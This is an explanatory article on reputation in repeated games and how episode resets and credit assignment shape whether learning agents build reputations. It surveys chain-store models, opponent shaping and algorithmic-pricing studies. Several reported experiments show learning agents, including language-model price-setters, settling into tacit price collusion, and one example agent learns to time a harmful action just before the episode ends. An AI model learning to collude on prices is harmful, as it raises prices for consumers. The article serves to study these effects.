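# How episode resets, persistent identities and cross-episode objectives shape reputation-building in learning agents

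## Reputation as an investment, and what a training process must do to reward it

*Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013), a survey for the Handbook of Game Theory, describes reputation as a link between past behaviour and expectations of future behaviour. For example, people trust an established jeweller more readily than a stranger selling watches on a subway platform. This link can make it worth taking a loss today. A shop refunds a customer who will never come back, or a firm fights a price war that loses it more than the rival would have taken, because other people will see this and act on it later.

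A learning agent, a program that adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to raise a numerical score, faces the same trade-off whenever it deals with others more than once. It can end up building a reputation without being told about reputation. It may also never learn to build one, even where a good reputation would be very valuable, because the benefit falls outside the score. Which of these happens depends a great deal on how the designers set up the training, as well as on how capable the agent is. The game theory of reputation, much of it from the 1980s and about firms, comes first because it gives the conditions that must hold for the investment to be worthwhile.

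### The chain-store game

The standard example has a chain store, the incumbent, with a branch in each of many towns. One town at a time, a local rival (the entrant) decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the incumbent either fights, by starting a price war, or accommodates and shares the market. Every later entrant sees what happened in the earlier towns. These payoffs come from Wolitzky's lecture *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (2024):

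| What happens in a town | Incumbent gets | Entrant gets |
|---|---|---|
| The entrant stays out | a | 0 |
| The entrant comes in and the incumbent accommodates | 0 | b |
| The entrant comes in and the incumbent fights | −1 | −1 |

Here b is positive and a is greater than 1, so the gain from keeping one entrant out exceeds the loss from one fight. An entrant that expects a fight with probability p has an expected payoff of (1 − p)b − p from entering. It therefore enters when p is below b/(1 + b), which is one half if b = 1.

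Reinhard Selten found that standard game-theoretic reasoning rules out the common-sense strategy of fighting the first few entrants to frighten off the rest. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) retell the argument in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*. In the last town, the incumbent has no later entrants to deter, so it accommodates, and the entrant, knowing this, enters. Fighting in the second-last town would help the incumbent only if it changed what happens in the last, which it can't, so the incumbent accommodates there too and the entrant enters. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every entrant enters and the incumbent never fights.

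This is a paradox because no amount of contrary evidence changes the theory's prediction. Wolitzky asks what entrant 101 should do if a chain store operates in a thousand towns and has fought each of the first hundred entrants. By Selten's logic, it should still enter and expect the chain not to fight. In *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974), Selten called this a "disturbing disagreement" between plausible play and theory, and thought that explaining what people do would require an account of limited rationality.

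One way out is to remove the last town. If the chain faces new entrants forever and cares enough about the future, then it is an equilibrium for the chain to fight any entry and for every entrant to stay away, meaning that no player gains by changing strategy alone. But as Milgrom and Roberts point out, it is also an equilibrium for every entrant to enter and the chain never to fight, and there are uncountably many others. Mailath and Samuelson's general objection to this approach is that describing the players as keeping up a reputation adds nothing to the analysis, because nothing in the game gives an entrant a reason to think that past fights predict future ones.

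### A small doubt about the incumbent

Two pairs of economists supplied that reason in the same 1982 issue of the Journal of Economic Theory. Both kept the finite row of towns but dropped the assumption that everyone is certain of the incumbent's motives. In Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), the entrants suspect that the incumbent may profit from price wars or enjoy them. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, they suspect that it follows a fixed rule of fighting every time. A player who always follows one fixed strategy, regardless of its payoff, is called a commitment type, and in this game it is the tough type. The incumbent's reputation is the probability that entrants assign to its being tough.

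An ordinary incumbent, with the payoffs in the table, can imitate the tough type until it first accommodates an entrant. After that, the remaining entrants know it is ordinary, Selten's argument applies, and they all enter. When many towns remain, an incumbent facing entry would lose 1 by fighting but nearly all its future deterrence by accommodating, so it would fight. Entrants can work this out, so they stay away, and the incumbent collects *a* in town after town without fighting.

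Near the end, when too little future is left to protect, the ordinary incumbent starts to randomise. Kreps and Wilson trace a case in which an entrant breaks even at a one-half chance of a fight and the initial suspicion of toughness is one in ten. (Their entrant gets b − 1 from a fight where the table has −1, but only the break-even chance matters, and b = 1 in the table gives the same one half.) Everyone stays out until three towns remain, and then an entrant comes in. The ordinary incumbent cannot fight for certain, because entrants would then learn nothing from a fight, and a one-in-ten suspicion is too low to keep anyone out with two towns left. It cannot accommodate for certain either, because a single fight would then prove toughness and be well worth making. It therefore fights with probability one third.

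The entrant faces a 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4 chance of a fight, which is below one half, so entering was the right choice. If the incumbent fights, the probability that it is tough rises by Bayes' rule to 0.1/0.4, or one quarter. The next entrant is then indifferent between entering and staying out, and stays out with probability 1/a. By fighting, the incumbent gives up 1 for a 1/a chance of gaining a, so it breaks even on average and is willing to randomise.

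The closing phase has a fixed maximum length, because each fight in it at least doubles the suspicion and a probability cannot exceed 1. A suspicion of one in a thousand reaches that limit after about ten doublings. Kreps and Wilson accordingly find that the entrant stays out when more than ten towns remain, whether the chain has fifty towns or fifty thousand. In Wolitzky's general statement, the phase lasts log μ / log π towns, where μ is the initial suspicion and π is a number between 0 and 1 that does not depend on the number of towns. So the incumbent's average payoff per town approaches a as the chain grows, whereas it is 0 if there is no initial suspicion.

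Milgrom and Roberts derive a similar cap from the entrants' payoffs. If staying out is always worth at least three quarters of what an unopposed entry would earn, an incumbent that always fights will face a limited number of entries, regardless of the number of towns. The cap is 4 entries if the suspicion starts at one in a thousand, 9 at one in a million and 14 at one in a billion. They also find that a reputation is worth more, and justifies a larger investment, when its owner will use it more often and with shorter waits between uses.

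Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with the observation that deterrence survives even if every entrant knows that the incumbent is ordinary, provided the entrants are unsure whether the other entrants know. The incumbent may then fight to protect its reputation with entrants who, as far as it can tell, are still in doubt.

A more serious worry is that the result depends on which odd type the theorist adds. Wolitzky notes that adding a small chance that the incumbent always accommodates changes nothing. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a clever choice of the initial uncertainty could produce almost any behaviour, and wrote that nothing in game theory helps to make that choice. A 1986 theorem by Fudenberg and Maskin, which Wolitzky summarises, largely supports their suspicion for games between long-lived players. It shows that a theorist can produce a wide range of outcomes by tailoring the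 type to the outcome.

### What a patient incumbent can guarantee

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, got around this by finding a lower bound on the long-lived player's payoff instead of predicting exactly how people play. This player meets a series of opponents who each play once. Its Stackelberg strategy is the fixed strategy it would most like to commit to if it could; in the chain-store game, that is to fight every entry. If opponents give some positive probability to the player always using this strategy, then whatever other possibilities they consider, its payoff in every Nash equilibrium exceeds the bound. As the player becomes more patient, the bound approaches what true commitment would earn.

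The proof limits how many times entrants can come in against an incumbent that always fights. An entrant comes in only if it thinks the probability of a fight is at most some break-even value q. When the incumbent fights, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability that it is the tough type by at least 1/q. That probability starts at μ and cannot exceed 1, so entrants come in at most log μ / log q times and stay out of every other town. This limit does not depend on how patient the incumbent is, so the fights barely reduce a patient incumbent's average payoff. Since the incumbent could always choose to fight every time, it must earn at least as much in any equilibrium as this policy would earn.

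The payoff this argument guarantees depends heavily on how patient the incumbent is. With a = 2, b = 1 and a one-in-a-thousand suspicion, at most nine entrants come in. In the worst case they are the first nine, and the incumbent gets −1 in each of those towns and 2 in every later one. If its discount factor δ (the value today of a unit of payoff one town later) is 0.999, its discounted average payoff per town is at least 1.97 out of a possible 2. The guarantee falls to 1.74 if δ = 0.99 and to 0.16 if δ = 0.9.

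The bound requires opponents to see the relevant behaviour. Fudenberg and Levine warn that it must change when players move in turn, because opponents may then be unable to tell different strategies apart from what they observe. This is not a problem in the chain-store game, because the incumbent wants entrants to stay away, and any entrant that doubts its toughness can test it by entering. Mailath and Samuelson describe a purchase game where it is a problem. The firm chooses high or low effort only after a customer decides to buy, so customers who do not buy never see any effort. There is an equilibrium in which the firm earns nothing, even though customers think it might be the type that always works hard. The bound also relies on opponents being short-lived, since it can fail when both sides are long-lived and each has a reputation to build.

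### What a learning algorithm adds up

The players so far know the payoffs and reason their way to a plan. A reinforcement-learning agent starts without a plan and improves by trying things. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, or into probabilities over actions. In most modern systems, a neural network computes the policy, and training changes the network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers. The agent gathers experience in episodes, each a bounded run of the task. For an agent learning the chain-store game, an episode might be one pass through twenty towns. A reset then returns the environment, and usually the agents' memories, to a starting state.

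The quantity that the algorithm tries to increase is the return, the sum of rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … 

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward twenty steps away counts for about 12 per cent as much as an immediate one. The discount plays the same mathematical role as the incumbent's patience, but the designer chooses it. If the algorithm adds up rewards only within an episode of twenty towns, the agent's objective includes nothing after the reset, even with γ = 0.999.

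*Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a typical arrangement in which agents meet at random to play the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Each agent sees its opponent's reputation, then chooses whether to cooperate or defect. An episode consists of a large number K of these rounds. Each agent learns from stored experiences and refreshes the store every episode, because the other agents are also learning and old experiences soon stop reflecting how they behave.

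Refreshing the data keeps it current, but it does not let an agent foresee how its own conduct will change what the others learn. A naive learner treats the other agents as a fixed part of its environment when it updates. It can still learn to build a reputation if the entrants already check the record and avoid incumbents who fight, because episodes in which the incumbent fights early then bring higher returns. It does not account for the slower effect of its fights on the entrants' *weights*, which makes the entrants more cautious in later episodes.

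Learners also need not reproduce Selten's unravelling. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), competing language-model agents learned to set prices in episodes of 16 periods. The prompt showed the period number, so the agents could have learned to undercut at the end, when no retaliation could follow. None of the policies did, and every pair that held its price kept holding it to period 100. In seven of nine training runs of one design, the policy charged twice its cost from the first period and matched a 10 per cent price cut in full. The paper tested a single kind of market, and other learners may well learn to undercut in the last period, but its results are a reason not to assume that the closing phase of the 1982 models applies to trained agents.

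Rosenthal's 1981 proposal is closer to what learners do. He thought that a player in a finite game with nothing hidden should treat it as a one-person decision problem, assigning a subjective probability to every later move by the others and working backwards. Kreps and Wilson objected that this leaves the analyst to make up the entrants' responses. The objection is much weaker for a learning agent, which learns those responses from experience, because its estimate of the return after a fight already averages over what the entrants did next.

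### The investment condition

Put together, these pieces suggest a way to keep account of when training favours building a reputation. The inequality that follows is this reference's own bookkeeping, not a theorem from the literature. A training process rewards an investment that costs c when

c < Σ (w × m × d × v)

where the sum runs over all later encounters and, for each of them:

- w is the weight that the training objective gives to the encounter. Inside an episode this is usually a power of the discount; for anything the objective leaves out, it is 0.
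- m is the chance that the benefit reaches the same learner that paid the cost.
- d is the change in the partner's behaviour, compared with what the partner would have done had the agent not paid.
- v is the value of the better treatment.

Suppose one fight lowers the incumbent's payoff by 1 but raises the entrant's chance of staying out by 0.05 in each of 20 later encounters, and the incumbent gains 2 each time the entrant stays out. If the objective counts every encounter in full and the learner that fought always receives the benefit, the expected gain is 20 × 0.05 × 2 = 2. This is twice the loss from fighting, so training favours the fight.

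If a reset comes right after the fight and the objective stops there, w is 0 for all the later encounters, and so is the gain. The entrants may be just as impressed as before and the encounters worth just as much, but the learner loses 1 and its training registers no benefit in return. (Another part of the training process could still pick up the benefit, which makes it a hidden incentive.) If all 20 encounters instead stay inside the episode, but there are 50 incumbents whom the entrants cannot tell apart, the fight makes entrants warier of all of them, m drops to 1/50, and the learner that fought gets back 0.04. If such effects add up, all 50 would be better off if each of them fought, since each would lose 1 and gain 2, but no single learner's return gives it a reason to fight.

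Milder changes can also determine whether fighting is worthwhile. A discount of 0.95 per encounter cuts the gain from 2 to about 1.22, which still justifies the fight, but a discount of 0.9 cuts it to about 0.79, which does not. With no discount but only ten encounters left before the reset, the gain is exactly 1, the break-even point, so this incumbent should fight only while more than ten remain. This resembles the closing phase in Kreps and Wilson's model, but it happens simply because the episode is running out and doesn't require anyone to reason backwards from its end.

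The theoretical results fit into the same account. In Selten's version, d is 0 everywhere because no entrant ever changes its decision. In Kreps and Wilson's, a fight in an early town may leave the entrants' beliefs unchanged, but d is still close to 1 for most of the game because every entrant would enter if the incumbent accommodated instead. The definition of d refers to what partners would have done otherwise because looking only for a visible change after each fight would miss most of the value of fighting.

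The most a single fight can achieve is permanent deterrence, with m and d equal to 1 in every later town, which is worth δv/(1 − δ) at discount factor δ. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) uses this maximum return to determine when fighting is not worthwhile under any beliefs. Kreps and Wilson's cut-off comes from the same calculation with a cost of 1. The ordinary incumbent accommodates the first entrant it meets if δ is below 1/(a + 1), which is one third when a = 2.

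Meeting that condition is not enough, though, because d can shrink over time. In Dilmé and Kolb's model, entrants receive outside news about the incumbent's type after every town. This news tends to erode the reputation an ordinary incumbent has built by fighting. If the cost of fighting exceeds a certain threshold, full deterrence never appears, however long the game lasts, and the threshold stays finite even as the incumbent becomes perfectly patient. Patience raises w, but it cannot make up for partners learning the incumbent's type from another source.

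*Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (Luo, 2024) studies games that the players' own actions can permanently end, as when an incumbent loses its position by letting a rival in. The game may end before the incumbent has fought often enough to convince anyone, so reputation can be useless even to a player who does not discount future payoffs. In the investment calculation, every later term is multiplied by the chance that play continues. But in Luo's chain-store example, if accommodating is itself likely enough to end the game, and entrants with the same beliefs always act the same way, the only equilibrium is one in which the incumbent always fights and nobody enters.

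The inequality takes d as given, but in practice d depends on the partners having a reason to treat past conduct as informative. They might suspect that the agent is a tough type, have learned in their own training to use past conduct, or have been programmed to read the record. If the partners are also learning, d will change as they do, so a value measured at one stage of training may be wrong at the next.

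A positive net benefit does not guarantee that the agent will learn to make the investment. In the worked example, the net benefit of a fight is 1. If each of the 20 later entrants would otherwise enter with probability 1/2, chance alone gives the incumbent's total payoff a standard deviation of about 4.5. Detecting the benefit at two standard errors would take roughly 160 episodes with the fight and 160 without. An untrained agent sees the immediate loss of 1 every time but the delayed gain only on average, so it may stop fighting long before it has collected that many episodes.

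## What an episode reset removes and what it leaves in place

The investment condition gives a weight of 0 to every encounter after a reset. That is right for the usual way of training, but "reset" is a loose word. The end of an episode can cut three different things, and a designer can cut one and keep the others:

- the state of the world, such as which shops are open and what they charge
- the agents' memories of each other, meaning whatever their policies read about earlier play
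- the sum of rewards that the learning algorithm tries to increase

Suppose the chain-store game restarts after 20 towns. If only the shops return to their starting state, the entrants still remember the old fights and the incumbent's objective still includes the effects of their reactions, so a reputation is worth as much as before. If the entrants' memories are also erased, a fight in town 19 can influence only one more entrant. The COOPER training set-up similarly resets every agent's reputation score with each episode. If the entrants keep their memories but the incumbent's return counts only rewards from the current episode, its reputation still helps it in the next episode, but the return from which it learns whether to fight excludes that benefit.

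An ordinary episode reset leaves the agents' weights unchanged. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical loop, in which the program initialises both agents' parameters once, then repeatedly resets the environment, collects an episode of play and updates the agents. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a series of such matches a lifetime. Every match starts from the same blank state, but the agents carry their parameters from one match to the next. An agent can therefore begin an episode with no memory of the last one and still behave differently because of it. For example, an entrant that lost money in a fight after entering in episode 7 may enter less often in episode 8, even though its observations in episode 8 contain no record of the fight.

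### Why later episodes earn no credit

Policy-gradient methods, a large family of reinforcement-learning algorithms, play an episode and then make each action more or less likely according to the return that followed it. Write a(k, t) for the action at step t of episode k, and G(k, t) for the return from that step to the end of the episode. Episode k contributes this to the update:

g(k) = Σₜ ∇ log π(a(k, t)) × G(k, t)

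Here π(a) is the probability the policy gave the action, and ∇ log π(a) is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. The return G sets how far to move them. Every term in g(k) comes from episode k. A reward from episode k+1 enters only the returns of episode k+1, so it never multiplies the log-probability of an action in episode k.

Suppose the incumbent fights in the last town of episode k and loses 1. The entrants' next update then makes them warier, and the incumbent earns 3 more in episode k+1 whatever it does there. The algorithm credits the fight with only the −1, so it makes fighting less likely. The extra 3 raises the returns to fighting and accommodating equally in episode k+1, and on average it doesn't change the policy, because ∇ log π averages to zero over actions sampled from the policy.

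The incumbent did influence its own future, and the influence is easy to write down. A naive learner with weights φ, facing an agent with weights θ, makes this update after an episode:

φ′ = φ + α ∇V(θ, φ)

V is the partner's own expected return, α is a step size, and the gradient is with respect to φ. Since θ appears on the right-hand side, the agent's conduct in one episode affects the partner's weights in the next. To account for this influence, the agent would have to add to its gradient the effect of φ′ on its next return multiplied by the effect of θ on φ′. A naive learner omits this term. An outer loop can account for the influence instead, as when Lee and colleagues score each policy change by the agent's results in all later matches of its lifetime.

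### A repeated game inside one episode

Reputation can still benefit an agent before the reset if the episode is long enough for the agent to build it and then gain from it. In the prisoner's dilemma that Lu and colleagues use, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3. Suppose the agent's partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the agent's last move. In a one-round episode, defecting is better, scoring 0 rather than −1. Over two rounds, constant defection and constant cooperation tie at −2. From three rounds on, constant cooperation scores higher, and over 20 rounds it totals −20, compared with −38 for constant defection. An agent can do slightly better by cooperating for 19 rounds and defecting in the last, for a total of −19.

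That last-round defection depends on the episode having a predictable end. If the episode continues after each round with probability c, a reward t rounds away is weighted by cᵗ, as it would be under a discount of c. (If there is also a separate discount γ, the effective discount is cγ.) Against tit-for-tat, cooperation is at least as good as defection in every round when c is one half or more, because no round is known to be the last. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, use a continuation probability of 0.98, which makes the average episode 50 rounds long.

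A fixed ending matters only to an agent that can tell how much time is left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the Last Moment problem. The agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump into a trap, which gives it a reward of 1 and then a penalty of 1 at every later step. An agent that sees the remaining time can learn to jump on the final step, so that the episode ends before the penalties begin. An agent without this information can do no better than stay put, unless the episode is a single step long. Leaving the remaining time out of the agent's input may not hide it, since an agent with memory can count the steps if every episode has the same length.

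Betraying a partner in the last round has the same structure as the jump, but a particular learner may not learn to do it. The language-model price-setters in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* could see the period number and still did not undercut at the end.

### Time limits that are not real endings

Designers often end episodes for convenience. Frequent restarts show the agent a wider range of situations, even when the task itself has no natural end. The algorithm then needs a rule for what the last state was worth. Many algorithms bootstrap, which means that they estimate the value of an action as the reward it brought plus the discounted estimated value of the state it led to:

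target = r + γv(s′)

When an episode truly ends, there is no next state, so the target is just the reward r. Pardo and colleagues describe using this target at a time limit as a common mistake, because the agent then learns as if nothing would have followed.

The choice of target can reverse whether an agent learns to defend its reputation or give it up. For example, an incumbent might have an unbroken record of fighting, which keeps entrants out and earns it 2 per town. At γ = 0.9, that record is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. Suppose an entrant then comes in at the time limit. If the algorithm treats the limit as a true ending, fighting has a target of −1 and accommodating has a target of 0. If it bootstraps instead, the target for fighting rises to −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17, while the target for accommodating stays at 0 because accommodating destroys the record. An agent that cannot see the clock learns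 from a mixture of the two kinds of target. If one in 20 visits to the good-record state falls on the time limit, and the algorithm treats each of those as an ending, its estimate of the record's value settles at about 13.8 instead of 20.

Pardo and colleagues found that bootstrapping at the time limit had large effects on what agents learned. They trained agents in three-step episodes on a small grid with a prize of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite corner. The standard agent always went for the nearer prize, even when it could not get there in time. The agent that bootstrapped at the time limit learned to go for the larger prize, which is the right policy if the time limit exists only in training. In a simulated hopping task, an agent trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps could keep hopping for at least a million steps.

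Bootstrapping therefore lets the sum of rewards continue past the reset, but only by adding an estimate of how play would have continued from the last state. The agent never experiences a transition from that state to the start of the next episode. If its estimates are accurate, its objective can include the value of a good record among entrants who remember it, yet still omit the effect of its fights on the entrants' weights in the actual next episode.

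### Reciprocity can pay and still go unlearned

A long or bootstrapped episode makes reciprocity profitable against a partner who reciprocates, but two learners may never become such partners. Lu and colleagues report that two naive learners in the iterated prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting whatever the other does, which is the worst joint outcome, and Lee and colleagues report the same tendency. The naive learners in both papers follow the exact gradient of their expected return, so noise does not explain the defection in these small games.

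This likely happens because an untrained partner cooperates about half the time and does not respond consistently to the agent's moves. Against such a partner, cooperating earns −2 per round on average and defecting earns −1. Both learners therefore move towards defection before either learns to respond in a way that makes cooperation worthwhile. Once both defect nearly always, a cooperative move earns 1 less than defecting and brings no later gain. In terms of the investment condition, w is large throughout, but d starts close to 0 and the learners' own updates keep it there.

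Nguyen, Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *Emergent Reciprocity Through Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a similar failure in a richer setting. Each quarter of a grid grew a different kind of berry, and four agents could leave berries for one another at a central place. At the end of an episode, each agent received a reward that grew exponentially with the number of kinds it had collected, so all four could have gained from sharing. Over 7,000 episodes, the agents almost entirely stopped putting berries down and hoarded them instead. They also rarely left their own quarter, so they may have had too little experience of the benefits of sharing.

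### Maximising the long-run average

The most direct remedy for the missing credit is to remove the boundary and treat the partner's learning as part of the environment. Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called FURTHER. It maximises the average reward per step, ρ, over an unlimited future, so that early and late rewards have equal weight. Its value function has this form:

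v(s, φ) = E[r − ρ + v(s′, φ′)]

The value v now depends on the partner's weights φ as well as the state of the world s, and the next value uses the *updated* weights φ′. An action that lowers the immediate reward but moves the partner's weights in a useful direction leads to a higher v, so the agent gets credit for it. In practice the agent cannot see the partner's weights, so a second network infers a summary of them from the partner's actions.

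The clearest test of FURTHER is a repeated game of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to go to the same concert but prefer different ones. The partner is a naive learner that starts out choosing its own favourite. The FURTHER agent keeps choosing its own favourite too, and gets zero reward until the partner's estimates change and the two start to meet there. After that it gets 2 per step. The agent consistently gave up early reward to change the partner's expectations in this way over 20 random seeds. LILI, an earlier method that also models the partner's learning but maximises a discounted return, often settled for the partner's favourite.

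The objective affects how long an agent should hold out for a better outcome. Suppose that giving in would earn 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, holding out for 2 per step is worthwhile only if the partner gives way within 68 steps. If the agent maximises average reward instead, any finite wait is worthwhile. Kim and colleagues found that raising LILI's discount factor towards 1 made learning unstable, and that LILI fell short at every discount factor they tried.

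FURTHER's derivation assumes that enough random exploration continues for the players to get from any policy to any other, so the long-run average does not depend on how they began. Under this assumption, an agent can always repair a lost reputation. The derivation therefore does not cover Luo's games, where one action can end the relationship permanently.

### Price-setters that keep facing the same rival

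Simpler learners can also do without resets. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two programs set prices against each other in a simulated market, period after period, until their behaviour settled. Both used Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated value Q(s, a) for each action *a* in each situation *s* and updates one entry at a time:

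Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [profit + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next situation s′. A situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so the programs had one period of memory. With 15 possible prices, there were 225 situations. The discount δ was 0.95. Each program began by choosing prices at random and did so less often over time. A session ended when neither program's best choices had changed for 100,000 periods. In a typical configuration, sessions took 850,000 periods on average.

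The programs settled on high prices without communicating or being told to cooperate. On a scale where 0 is the profit from ordinary competition and 1 is monopoly profit, their profits reached between 0.7 and 0.9 across the settings tested, and 0.85 in the main experiment. The figure was 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The rival then cut its price too. For example, a rival charging 1.78 lowered its price by about 13 per cent. In most cases both programs were back at their old prices after five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3 to 4 per cent on average, and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. When the programs had no memory, or when δ was only 0.35, profits fell close to the competitive level.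 This fits the investment condition, since a program without memory cannot respond to a price cut (d = 0), and a low δ shrinks w.

These programs are also naive learners, yet they succeed where naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma end up in mutual defection. The difference seems to be partly due to the learning rule. When Arslan and colleagues trained a small language model to set prices in a similar market by policy gradient alone, its prices stayed near the competitive level. The same happened with a simple table trained by policy gradient, but that table reached high prices when trained by Q-learning.

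### Is it punishment?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and confirmed the basic pattern. Prices were high, the rival cut its price after a forced cut, and a one-period cut did not pay in 92 per cent of pairs. They then switched learning off and found that forcing a program to *raise* its price set off the same response as forcing a cut. In nine pairs out of ten, all 225 situations led back to the same resting prices or cycle, so prices would have returned to their high level after any disturbance.

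The response also did not deter the most profitable deviations. A program that planned its best course against its partner's fixed policy could have earned 17.5 per cent more on average. When the programs faced a scripted partner that cooperated until it was undercut and then punished forever, 77 per cent of them undercut it within four periods. On this account, prices stay high because the programs stopped experimenting before they found the profitable deviations. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reaches a compatible theoretical result, in which prices lock in once experimentation ends.

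Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. After a small forced price cut, both programs lowered their prices further before recovering, and the researchers thought this was hard to explain as a mechanical drift back to the resting prices. They also found that in about half of their sessions, each program was playing a best response to the other along the path of play. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reply that this check tested one-step changes, while theirs tests whole plans. Their newer evidence seems stronger on what the finished policies would do, though it comes from one kind of market and one learning rule.

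The 1,024 pairs, unlike the original programs, restarted from random prices every 10,000 steps, so Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs with no resets. The same pattern appeared, and the best plan still gained 10.4 per cent. Resets made little difference, as one would expect. At δ = 0.95, a profit 100 periods away counts for about 0.6 per cent of its value, so a 10,000-step episode already contains nearly everything the objective could reward.

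Another objection, made by Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel in *Artificial Collusion*, is that Q-learning can find collusive equilibria only on timescales too long to matter for the firm's objective. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), neural-network algorithms learned collusive strategies faster than Q-learning in some runs, which weakens this objection somewhat. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes, however, that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widely used in real pricing.

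What the programs learn is specific to the partner they trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new rivals, profits fell from 0.85 to about 0.2 on their scale, then recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched learning off and found that re-pairing cut their price index from 0.67 to 0.13, where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price.

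Arslan and colleagues had four agents either keep the same partner throughout training or change partners at random whenever an episode ended. Keeping the partner raised profits by 0.27 on the competition-to-monopoly scale, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.20 to 0.35. Resting prices rose about as much when agents could not see their rival's prices and so could not punish a cut. The researchers suggest that two learners who keep meeting draw on the same run of prices, so their estimates drift upwards together, but only about half of the predictions they drew from this explanation came out in the right direction.

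They also tested whether the episode boundaries could explain the difference in profits. With only two agents, re-pairing always brings back the same partner, so it changes little other than the timing of episode endings. When they ran this version with plain Q-learners, the difference disappeared. It was −0.025 over 25 further sets of runs, with an interval from −0.065 to 0.015.

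## Recognisable agents against anonymous partners

An agent can keep its reputation when its partners change. A shop that serves a new customer every day can still profit from a good name if customers can tell it apart from other shops. If they can't, a customer who gets a refund learns only that shops in general give refunds, and all the shops share the extra trade. Indistinguishable incumbents share the benefit of a reputation for toughness in the same way, which is why having 50 of them cut m to 1/50 in the investment condition.

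### What a favour brings back

The prisoner's dilemma from the previous section shows how much this matters. Adding 2 to every payoff does not change the incentives. The payoffs become 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 2 for a lone defector and −1 for a lone cooperator. Whatever the partner does, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2.

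Suppose 14 players meet in pairs, each round has a 0.9 chance of leading to another, and each favour prompts exactly one extra favour in return. What the first player can expect to get back depends on the matching:

| Matching | Who receives the return favour | Expected value to the first player |
|---|---|---|
| The same partner throughout | The first player, in the next round | 1.8 |
| Named partners met at random, with a record that everyone sees | The first player, in the next round, from whomever it meets | 1.8 |
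| Named partners met at random, who remember only their own encounters | The first player, when the same two next meet | 0.82 |
| Unnamed partners met at random | Whomever the partner meets next | 0.14 |

Doing the favour reduces a player's reward by 1, so it is worthwhile only with a fixed partner or a shared record. When partners have names but remember only their own encounters, the return favour goes to the player who did the original one, but it takes 13 rounds on average, and the game has often ended by then. When partners have no names, the return favour comes immediately but goes to the wrong player 12 times out of 13.

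Names are therefore of limited use in a large population unless they are linked to records of past behaviour. The economist Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that when everyone can observe who cheated, players who meet at random can sustain the same payoffs as players in fixed pairs (summarised in Duffy and Ochs, 2008, *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*).

The opposite extreme is a group whose members share every reward and punishment. Suppose outsiders treat the group well only if enough members cooperated, and members sometimes fail to cooperate by accident. One member's choice then matters only if the number of cooperators would otherwise be exactly one short of the threshold. Outsiders can make this likelier by setting the threshold near the expected number of cooperators, but then the group often misses it by chance and everyone suffers. A lower threshold avoids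 this, but the chance that one member's choice matters then shrinks exponentially as the group grows. Wolitzky (2022) reports a theorem in *Cooperation in Large Societies* that such collective incentives work only if players' patience grows almost exponentially with the size of the group.

### One set of weights in every seat

Anonymity still matters in self-play under the usual update rule, even though a single network often plays every seat in the game and any favour therefore goes to a copy of the same network. The rule credits each action only with the return of the seat that took it. If a favour by seat 3 ends up helping seat 9, it raises the return credited to seat 9's actions but not to seat 3's.

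A single round of the prisoner's dilemma shows the effect. If a player cooperates with probability p and its partner with probability q, the player's expected payoff is

V = 2q − p

With shared weights, p and q are always equal, so V = p and both players would gain from more cooperation. But ordinary self-play treats the partner as fixed during each update. It therefore uses only the direct effect of p on V, which is −1, and the network learns to defect against itself.

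An algorithm that took the gradient through both seats would get a net gradient of 2 − 1 = +1 towards cooperation, and would learn to cooperate even in one anonymous round. Giving every seat the group's total reward would also produce cooperation, as would an outer loop that scored whole populations of copies. None of these would involve reputation, because cooperation would be rewarded without any agent expecting anything from another.

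When agents share weights, an update that makes the network slightly more likely to punish strangers changes every agent's behaviour at once. The network can treat its partners differently only if its observations distinguish them. These points follow from the update rule, and none of the experiments below tests them by varying whether agents share weights.

### How strangers can punish a defector

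Kandori shows, in a result Wolitzky restates, that strangers can sustain cooperation without names or records. Each player cooperates until a partner defects against it, and from then on defects against everyone. One defection thus creates a second defector, those two can create two more, and defection keeps spreading.

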